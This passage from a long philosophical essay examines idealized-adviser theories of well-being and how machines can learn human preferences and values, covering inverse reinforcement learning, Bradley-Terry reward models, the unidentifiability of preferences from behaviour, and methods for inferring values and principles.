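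Sobel answers that information makes sure you desire the thing itself and not something you wrongly imagine. If you want to find out which ice cream you like best, it makes sense to clean your palate between flavours and change the order in which you taste them, in case toothpaste spoiled the first one. This is so even though your favourite flavour is just the one you like best.

This is a good reason to add information, but it doesn't justify everything on Yudkowsky's list. Fred could know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. To remove that desire, we have to side with his wish not to hate. In an essay on the limits of idealized values, Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should take priority, since both are just desires that Fred has. Most of us are glad to side with the wish not to hate, but perhaps only because we disapprove of murder. If Fred were a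 kind man who wished he were more ruthless, we would probably side with his kindness.

### One adviser for every life

In a review, Norlin (1995) summarised two objections that Connie Rosati raised that year to fully informed advisers. One is that you may not care what your adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to know how this feels to them, and so may want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, she may care as little about the adviser's wish as someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate-lover's recommendation.

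Rosati's other objection is that nobody could be such an adviser. You can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change your tastes. But you have to be one sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to other people, and another sort to appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled character from which to compare them.

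Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Norlin also points out that the objections apply only to advisers who know everything about your options. We could instead ask what you would want if you knew as much as you are capable of knowing. That adviser is much more like you, though it may miss what is good about a life you could enjoy only if you changed.

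Before writing his reply to Enoch, Sobel had called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The two papers are compatible, because there can be a good reason to want an informed adviser even if no adviser could do the job. As crazy88 explains in a post, Sobel thought that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil your judgement of another. An adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life as a monk after a life as a gambler may be nothing like having been the monk, and the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to perfection might also decide that someone as limited as you would be better off dead.

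Sobel also objects that your informed self would give different advice at different times. Suppose we could ask the nurse to rate both lives out of ten after a decade in one of them.

| | Hospital life | Clinic life |
|---|---|---|
| After ten years at the hospital | 9 | 4 |
| After ten years at the clinic | 3 | 8 |

She ends up preferring whichever life she chose, and both lives average 6. The philosophy paper *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that only your feelings about a life while you are leading it count. On that view, the hospital is the better choice, by 9 to 8. But the comparison means little unless she would use the scale the same way after either decade, and ten years of difficult cases may have changed what she would call a nine.

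Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of you, developed in different ways, would vote and make deals with each other. No single adviser would need to have lived every life, although the members might still think you would be better off dead. The two nurses would tie at one vote each, so the result would depend on who else had a seat. That is a serious problem if the vote is supposed to define what is good for her, but less so if she only wants advice, because she can learn something from an imperfect parliament, as she can from a few older colleagues.

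### Which improved self is yours

Carlsmith's objection would apply even if a perfect adviser were possible. He imagines a robot whose programmers have written its goal, making as many paperclips as possible, in a slot in its machinery. They could make the robot far more intelligent, then check the slot to see whether its goal was the same. He assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are mixed together, and the theory was supposed to extract a clear set of values from the mixture. So we can't test an improvement to a person by checking whether it left their values unchanged. If people's preferences were a fixed but unknown computation, as Nesov thinks, there might be a correct way to extract them. But Carlsmith doubts that most people have settled even how they would want to work out their values.

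The improved self may also be very strange. Carlsmith thinks he would need a brain the size of a galaxy to have anything like full information. He imagines this "galaxy Joe" showing him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny machines to compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and abstract jazz, and says it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows he would agree if he went through the same changes, but he still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or just become an alien.

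A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she reads it, she will think it gave her insight, but for now it looks to her like brainwashing. Full information presumably includes the novel, and Brandt's test would have her picture its scenes repeatedly.

One possible test for manipulation is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything. If a speaker could have made her an egoist or a saint with equal ease, her new view probably comes more from the speaker than from the reasons. But people come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few think they have been tricked. And the novel might work only because of what it says, in which case it would pass the test.

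### Choosing how to improve yourself

Someone has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. Carlsmith considers whether we could do this without relying on the person's own attitudes, and thinks full information is the best candidate. Once you knew every fact, you would have nothing left to learn. But if Hume is right, more facts won't settle a conflict between two things you want for their own sake. The order in which you learn the facts might also change the result. And if we also require the improved self to be calm or empathetic, we are relying on our own values, because no fact makes a calm judgement about value better than an excited one.

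We could instead let your present attitudes decide how you should reflect. If you trust your judgement more after a night's sleep, for example, we would ask what you would want then. But you may be as torn about how to reflect as you are about the jobs. Your views about reflection would also be the one thing that reflection couldn't correct. If someone would happily commit himself for life to the first ideology he met, we would have to accept the result. Carlsmith notes that people don't treat their own methods as beyond correction. If a method you trust led to the conclusion that you should abandon something you love, you might well stop trusting the method.

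The remaining possibility is to ask how your improved self would want you to improve. This is circular, since we don't yet know which improved self to ask. It isn't enough to require that a process produce someone who approves of it, because brainwashing can do that. Someone turned into a paperclip-maker would be grateful for the change because it led to more paperclips. Adding checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of you spent a thousand years checking each step, you could still wonder whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake.

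These objections seem decisive against the idea that one improved self defines what is good for you, but improved selves can still be useful. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of him would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so doing those things would be a mistake by almost any version's standards. Where the versions disagree, he treats them as advisers he can follow or ignore. When a friend worried about having an evil idealized self, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject it.

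Someone might still defend deferring to reflection with a wager like Dai's, that you gain by following a good method if all good methods lead to the same values, and lose nothing if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied, much as cousin_it did to Dai, that people who already have convictions do have something to lose. The altruist could lose hers by following a method that was no better justified than the others.

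### A theorem about thinking first

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, under fairly broad conditions, free evidence can't lower the expected utility of your decision. His theorem assumes you already know how much you value each outcome. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar result for someone who is still working that out.

In London and Mohseni's opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, sharing it and fighting over it. Then they think about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing gives both what they care about. London and Mohseni call this refinement. You distinguish two ways of carrying out an option and decide how much you value each.

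Let A be the option you now think best, and U(A) its value to you. Refinement splits A into two versions, which you will come to value at u₁ and u₂. Let q be the chance that you would end up with the first version if you chose A without distinguishing them. You don't yet know u₁, u₂ or q, but you have beliefs about what they might be. The theorem needs two main assumptions.

- Reflection: the value you give A now equals the value you expect to give it after thinking, so U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂], where E means the average over everything you think you might conclude.
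- Uncertainty: you think there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

It also assumes that q is never 0 or 1, that thinking itself doesn't make you worse off, and that you can choose between the two versions. Under these conditions, the expected value of your best option after refinement is strictly higher than U(A). This is because you get a weighted average of the two versions' values if you don't refine, while refining lets you choose the larger value, which is above the average whenever the two differ.

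Suppose the nurse values the clinic job at 60 and the hospital job at 55. She then notices that she could do the clinic job in two ways, with routine cases all week or with one day a week in its minor injuries room. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the difference won't matter to her, in which case both versions are worth 60. Otherwise one will be worth 70 and the other 50, but she can't yet tell which. If she accepts without thinking about it, she is equally likely to end up with either version, so the job is worth 60 on average. If she thinks first, she can expect

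½ × 60 + ½ × 70 = 65.

If the clinic's manager decides who works in the minor injuries room, she can't pick the better version and this gain disappears.

London and Mohseni also prove that if each round of thinking involves the same loss and has a smaller expected gain than the one before, you should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If the nurse expects gains of 5, 2 and 1 from three rounds, and the sleep she loses in each is worth 1.5, she should stop after two, with an expected net gain of 4.

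Refinement can also help when someone doesn't know how to weigh two values. The hospital offers more interesting work, while the clinic offers more evenings at home. If the nurse looks at the hospital job in more detail, she may find a day surgery unit that is better than the clinic in both respects, so she needn't decide how much an evening is worth. London and Mohseni prove only that this has some chance of happening, provided she hasn't already ruled out the possibility.

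The theorem covers only cases in which someone works out more precisely what she is already committed to. London and Mohseni exclude experiences that transform what a person wants, such as the nurse's ten years at the hospital. The reflection assumption also fails if she can predict which way she will change. If she expects to care less about her evenings by next year, she values the clinic more now than she expects to then.

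But the two main assumptions don't rule out manipulation. Suppose the nurse now values both versions of the clinic job at exactly 60. A hypnotist will toss a coin to decide which version to make her love. Afterwards she will value that one at 70 and the other at 50. Each version's average value is still 60, and the two values will differ, so the theorem's conditions hold and according to the theorem she gains 10. By her present values she gains nothing, because she gets a job worth 60 either way. So before she can use the theorem, she has to know whether her new values would make her old ones more precise or replace them, a distinction Carlsmith found hard to draw.

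### When to stop

A person can still look for signs that reflection has begun to replace her values. One sign is that her conclusion depends on which argument she hears first, as it might have with the nurse's two colleagues. The nurse could test this by reading an essay on each side, writing down her view after each, and repeating the process a week later in the opposite order. If she sides with whichever essay she read last, she will probably just change her mind again after a third. She should treat the question as undecided and rely on the beliefs she held after every reading. The test is imperfect because she will already know the essays the second time. She could also pass it and still be wrong because, as Carlsmith notes, a harmful idea might persuade her in any order.

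So she should also ask whether her earlier self could understand her reasons. If she has stopped caring about free evenings because her son is now sixteen and always out, she could have explained that to herself ten years ago in a sentence. But if all she can say is "you'd see it if you had been through what I have", the change is at what Yudkowsky calls a long distance. Her earlier self needn't have shared the feeling. Before her son was born, she could understand that parents come to love their children, though she couldn't yet feel that love.

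Reasons the nurse can't explain may still be good enough for holding back. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. So if the nurse has a strong but unexplained sense that she shouldn't give up nursing, she can reasonably wait. She should give less weight to an equally unexplained urge to sell her house and join a commune.

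It also matters whether she could undo the step. If the hospital will take her for six months while the clinic keeps her place open, she can act on an argument that only half convinces her. The harder it would be to go back, the better she should understand her reasons before she starts. She also has to ask whether she would still want to go back. Carlsmith describes machines that produce such bliss that people who spend time in them come to think nothing else matters as much. Few of them will want to leave, even if they can. Before the six months begin, the nurse could write down what would make her return to the clinic, such as missing supper with her son more than twice a week, and give the note to her sister.

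## What a machine can learn from choices alone

The nurse's sister can understand a short note because she has known the nurse all her life. A machine that sorts job adverts or books shifts for the nurse has to learn her preferences from data, which computer scientists call value learning. Her choices are the easiest data to collect, and the easiest way to use them is a version of the oracle method, which assumes that she preferred whatever she chose.

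A program could just copy a person's choices, but to predict what she would do in a new situation, it also needs to know what she wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past sales hardly show what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists estimated what car owners want and used that to calculate how they would respond. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off.

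### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward, which is a number for each situation or action, and a program learns by trial and error to get a high total. The reward for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward for driving is much harder to write down. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, you would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

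In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked backwards from someone's behaviour to find a reward that would make that behaviour the best available. Researchers later used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

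The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the nurse cycles to work through a park, although the main road is quicker. She may like trees, dislike lorries or want the exercise. Her reward could even be zero everywhere, in which case every route would be equally good to her, including the one through the park. Watching her in other places doesn't rule this out, because the zero reward still fits after any series of experiments, as Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

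Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding rules of thumb. They looked for rewards that made the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives, and favoured small rewards that were zero in most situations. These rules are sensible, but they come from the programmer, not the behaviour.

A reward that fits the behaviour can also be the wrong one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) gave a program complete information about how a simulated agent behaved. The program found a reward that closely reproduced the behaviour but wasn't the agent's real one, and more data couldn't have helped. They prove you can recover the reward, apart from an added constant, if you see the agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. But they assume the agent's choices are random in a particular way, with better options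 more likely but never certain. This assumption also rules out the zero reward in most cases, because someone who cared about nothing would choose completely at random.

### Scores from comparisons

Developers of chatbots rely on a similar assumption. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most preference tuning uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the scores of two answers are r(A) and r(B), the probability that someone chooses A is

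P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time. The gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B), is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choices the same.

During training, the program adjusts its scores to reduce a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. When people split 70 to 30 between two answers, the average penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.61 if the more popular answer scores 0.85 higher, and 0.73 if it scores 2 higher. Training therefore moves the gap between the scores towards 0.85.

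The model's predictions can also be wrong. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the scores of A and C differ by about 1.7, so people should choose A over C about 84% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

We can't tell from the percentages whether the 30% who chose B made a mistake, because the same formula describes both cases. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use it for someone who always picks what she likes best at that moment, partly for reasons an observer can't see. On that view, none of her choices is a mistake. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often call the same person "noisily rational" and treat her less frequent choices as errors.

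The split may also come from disagreement between people. If seven people in ten always prefer a short answer and three always prefer a long one, the scores are the same as if all ten chose the short one seven times in ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model can then act as a hidden rule for weighing some people's wishes against others', and can give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

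The Bradley-Terry model gives the higher score to whatever people choose more often, whether or not the 30% are errors. But choices can depend on how someone asks the question, and the rule is also a poor guide to the preferences of people who often do things they regret.

### A slice of cake

On Sunday a woman resolves to stop eating cake, but on Wednesday a colleague brings one to work and she has a slice. The same thing happens most weeks. Most of us would say that she wants to give up cake but can't resist it, whereas a program that counts her Wednesday choices would infer that she wants cake.

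Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could find the right explanation from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. Her behaviour, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. An explanation is a planner and a reward that together produce her behaviour:

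p(R) = π.

The machine is given π and has to work out both p and R. This is like being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to work out what they are.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To give up cake | Sensibly, except when cake tempts her |
| Fully rational | To make resolutions on Sundays and eat cake on Wednesdays | She always does what she most wants |
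| Reward-free | Nothing | She follows fixed habits |
| Anti-rational | To avoid both resolutions and cake | She always does what she least wants |

All four explanations fit, and we can construct all but the ordinary one for anybody. For the fully rational explanation, we set the reward at 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and use a planner that chooses the highest reward. For the anti-rational one, we negate those rewards and use a planner that chooses the lowest. For the reward-free one, we set every reward to zero and use a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Any other reward would lead to the same behaviour with that planner, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

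When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit her behaviour, and the shortest program that describes them.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now produces π.
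3. Add a few more instructions to build the fully rational, reward-free or anti-rational explanation from π, as above.
4. Each of these explanations is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest one.

A similar argument shows that every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. We reverse the reward and change the planner so that it reverses any reward before using it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The opposite of the ordinary explanation is that the woman wants to eat cake, usually works against her own wishes, and on Wednesdays fails to stop herself from eating it.

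The proof depends on using a programming language in which these steps are short. You could invent a language with a one-letter name for the right explanation, but you would first have to know which explanation was right. Explanations that are about equally simple can also differ greatly in probability. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely. The ordinary explanation could therefore be much more likely than the others even if its program were only slightly shorter.

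Armstrong and Mindermann think the true explanation of her choices is much longer than the others. It has to specify how strong each temptation is, how far each slice of cake goes against what she wants, and the same for all her other biases. A machine needs only her policy, π, to predict what she will do. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do. These are good reasons to believe the claim, but the paper presents it as a conjecture and not as part of the proof.

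More observation wouldn't help, because the machine can already predict what the woman would do and say in any situation. If she says on Thursday that she regrets the cake, the explanation that assumes she is fully rational is that she wants to say so on Thursdays.

So a machine could predict her perfectly and still not know whether to order her a cake. Suppose the right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If the machine always orders cake and she doesn't want it, she ends up 2 worse off than she could have been. If it tosses a coin, she ends up 1 worse off on average, whatever she wants. The machine can't guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem with the same limit, which says that whatever the machine does, some reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

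### Deciding which choices are mistakes

The woman's resolution and her slice of cake are both verdicts. A machine that takes both as final assumes she never makes mistakes, so it should help her make resolutions on Sunday and bring her cake on Wednesday. If it follows only the resolution, it assumes the cake was a mistake. It could also trust what she says about the kind of life she wants, but that assumes she is right about it. So even the oracle method requires an assumption about which verdicts are errors, even if the assumption is that none are.

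Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since many people would say what a woman wants is a fact about her, unlike what she ought to do.

Looking for principles doesn't avoid the problem either. A simple rule fitted nine of the nurse's ten verdicts, so we suspected that the exception, her preference for hospital B over A, was a slip. But we had also assumed that she occasionally makes slips. Her verdicts fit equally well if she makes none and her tastes are slightly complicated.

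Looking inside a person's brain might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice stays in, which makes sense if she wants his money and thinks she will probably win because her cards are good. It also makes sense if she is in love with him, wants him to win, and thinks he will because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and stayed in because they were good, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

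### A fact about people or a way of seeing them

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong makes the more radical claim that "she wants to give up cake" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described an "intentional stance", in which you treat something as a rational agent and predict what it will do by working out what it ought to believe and want. The purpose of Armstrong's preference stance is instead to find out what people want so that we can give it to them, and it allows for people being irrational.

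Armstrong says the usual interpretation seems obvious because evolution gave us an instinct for understanding one another, which he calls an empathy machine. People once used the same instinct to explain thunder as an angry god. "Thor is angry" seems simple to us, though a full description of an angry mind is far more complicated than the physics of lightning. A machine without this instinct might predict us perfectly and conclude that we are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that "it would not be wrong".

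Veedrac, a LessWrong user, objected that people plainly have preferences. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denies this has made a factual mistake. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can use a temperature scale in which higher numbers mean hotter or one in which they mean colder, and neither is much simpler, but that doesn't make hot and cold subjective. Armstrong replied that he doubts a generic outside observer would find any specific preferences in us, but that this doesn't bother him much, because we can define our preferences well enough with our own empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then asked about an observer who also understood everything about feelings.

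Veedrac seems right that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't rule out facts about what people want. The proof is about what can be inferred from behaviour, and feelings may be further evidence. If the woman enjoys her cake, it is hard to believe that she has done what she least wanted. But feelings don't settle the whole question. She enjoys the cake on Wednesday and is ashamed of it on Thursday, and an observer who understood both feelings perfectly would still have to decide how much each one counts. Veedrac's example of agony avoids this problem because hardly anyone has mixed feelings about agony.

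### Building in a theory of mistakes

One response is to tell the machine what kinds of mistake people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman made an early attempt at this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They were worried about people like the man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop. A program that treated his smoking as random error might predict him well and still get his values wrong. So they allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which something d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

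This can explain why the woman eats cake she had resolved not to eat. Suppose k is 1, and a slice gives her 10 units of pleasure when she eats it and 15 units of discomfort the next day. On Sunday the cake is three days away, so she values eating it at 10/4 − 15/5 = −0.5 and resolves not to. On Wednesday she values it at 10 − 15/2 = 2.5 and eats it. Her likes and dislikes are the same on both days. Without discounting, the slice is worth −5, so the program would conclude that she would be better off without it.

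Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from sophisticated people, who do. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Their program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and calculates how likely each is, given the route someone took.

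They then compared its conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 50 people saw someone go to the doughnut shop twice and take the long route to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. That is close to an even split, but a program that made no allowance for temptation concluded that the person preferred doughnuts. In another experiment, participants weren't told how well the walker knew the area. They often suggested that the walker didn't know something relevant, such as that a nearer doughnut shop was open. Both they and the program thought temptation was a less likely explanation than false beliefs or a simple preference.

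These results suggest that the program makes roughly the same assumptions as people. They can't show that the assumptions are right, because human judgement was the standard. Evans and colleagues wanted future researchers to find a different standard.

Even a correct theory of someone's mistakes may not be enough to infer their preferences from their choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. The paper's numbers, in the first row of the table, explain this behavior, but the numbers in the second row explain it just as well.

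| What she wants | Buying | Exercising | Benefit afterwards | Total if she exercises | Total if she buys and goes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 | −1 |
| To own a membership | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose we know that she is naive and discounts each step into the future as in the cake example. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 in the first row and −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 in the second, compared with 0 for going home. Before she buys, buying is worth 1 more to her than going home in both rows. So both sets of numbers predict the same behaviour, even if her choices are somewhat random. But a helpful machine should get her to exercise in the first row and leave her alone in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment they consider, for any reward there is another that produces the same behaviour, but under which a person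 without the bias should act differently.

### People who are still learning

Someone may also choose badly because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a viewer who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation program records what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

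The first assumption is only that she eventually learns to choose well, meaning that her average regret per film shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total enjoyment she has missed by not always choosing the best kind of film. Under this assumption, the program can learn what to recommend just by suggesting whatever she watched last. If every film is worth between 0 and 1, the program's total regret is at most 1 more than hers.

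But it can't learn the rest of her preferences. Suppose she watches a thriller every night from the start. She may enjoy only thrillers, or she may enjoy all films equally. Whatever the program guesses, it will be badly wrong in one of these cases, however long it observes her. If the streaming service loses its thrillers, the program has no basis for choosing what to offer her instead.

The results are better if she chooses somewhat at random, picking films she thinks she likes more often, while her opinion of each kind becomes accurate over time. Suppose she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, thrillers score ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies score ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than horror films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks towards zero as she goes on watching,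 once she has tried every kind. (They leave open whether a program can do as well by a different measure, which compares how often it expects her to choose each kind with how often she would if she knew her own tastes.)

The program learns more from a viewer who sometimes picks a worse film than from one who always picks the best, provided it has an accurate measure of how random her choices are. If she were twice as sensitive to differences between films as the program assumed, those differences would be half as large as it estimated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that real people don't fit this description exactly.

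The cake-eater may have eaten cake on 200 Wednesdays without getting any closer to what she wants, yet under the formula this would count as strong evidence that she likes Wednesdays with cake. The theorems are about what happens after a great many choices, but the nurse will have only a few jobs in her life. If Dai is right that people partly make up their preferences as they go along, she may also have no settled preference between hospitals and clinics for her choices to converge on.

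## Teaching a machine the reasons behind choices

If the recommendation program had learned why its viewer liked thrillers, it might have found a good replacement when the streaming service no longer had them, such as a ghost story if she liked the suspense or a comedy about a detective if she liked the detectives. Some researchers therefore want machines to learn why people choose as they do. This is the principle-seeking method, with a machine doing most of the search for principles.

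### From preferences to reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that AI developers usually treat preferences as basic, although people construct them from values and reasons. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. If you call a film funny or a friend honest, you also say what is good about them, and a machine needs to know this to predict how you would rank options you have never compared.

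Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages.

1. Evaluate: judge the options separately by each value that matters to the person. For the nurse, the hospital does better on interesting work and the clinic on evenings at home.
2. Commensurate: weigh these judgements against each other. The weights can change with the situation, and two options stay unranked if the person has no way to compare them.
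3. Decide: choose an action that fits the resulting ranking, even if the ranking has gaps.

This resembles Dietrich and List's theory of features and weights, but here applying a single value can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do. A machine could try to run the stages backwards, from the nurse's decisions to her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone contain too little information for this. They suggest also using language models, which have learned from human writing roughly how people use words like "helpful".

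They also suggest a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. The machine should assume that people make mistakes because their time and attention are limited, and give more weight to choices they thought about for longer. That would probably favour the Sunday resolution over the Wednesday cake. The assumption is sensible but can fail, since the women who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster presumably thought about the choice for longer but ended up less satisfied.

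Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is good enough for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip can usually say how much money they would give up for quality, or how much time for comfort. They object to relying on such scores for an assistant that helps someone with every kind of decision for years.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains how a machine could predict preferences that a person has never shown. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because he surely values his health. In this theory, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its impact on every other outcome x that the person cares about:

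V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

The impact is the difference between what she can expect if o happens and what she can expect if it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. In the same way, a machine given the value the nurse places on supper with her son could estimate what a new bus route would be worth to her before she had heard of it. A utility function can record that she would like both the bus and the supper, but not that she wants the bus for the sake of the supper.

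De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are less complicated than many researchers assume. The paper contains no experiment, and its examples support a narrower claim about things people want as a means to something else. A machine would still have to learn r(o) for everything a person wants for its own sake, and if Yudkowsky is right, there are many such things and they have little in common. The formula also uses the person's own probabilities, so the machine would inherit her false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless.

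In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also criticise bare preferences. If someone ranks her career above her friends, the ranking doesn't show whether she is ambitious or under pressure. But they think that values written as plain text are little better. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas. People also write slogans, which may show little more than which side they are on.

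Their alternative is to record what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, as in Edelman's example of the man who searches for jokes. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model interview people to find this out. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her not to, because of the Bible, but on reflection they said they would look for things like opportunities for her to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form a network called a moral graph, which an algorithm uses to pick out the wisest values. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought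 the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

This method looks for principles that justify a choice and doesn't try to explain anyone's first reaction. But someone who believes abortion is wrong may agree that the girl should talk to a mentor and still complain that the interview left out that belief. Edelman and colleagues admit that approaches like theirs are still mostly theoretical.

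### Inferring principles from choices

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge and improve its own answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start instead with pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one, and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices.

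1. Show a language model one pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test each principle on the pairs. The model decides which answer the principle favours, or that it doesn't apply.
5. Discard principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keep those with the most right answers minus wrong ones.

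Suppose there are 200 pairs. A principle that applies to all of them and gets 130 right scores 130 − 70 = 60. Another that applies to only 30 pairs and gets them all right scores 30. So the method favours broad, rough principles over narrow, accurate ones.

A language model usually agrees with people about which answer is better even without being given principles, because its developers trained it on similar judgements. To test whether the principles made a difference, Findeis and colleagues reversed every recorded preference in one collection. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed preferences without principles, and with 66% when given principles inferred from 65 other pairs of answers. When they used 324 pairs instead, it agreed with 34% without principles and 61% with them. The principles made little difference with the original preferences. So the method can find real patterns in people's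 choices, but this is hard to show when the choices are ordinary.

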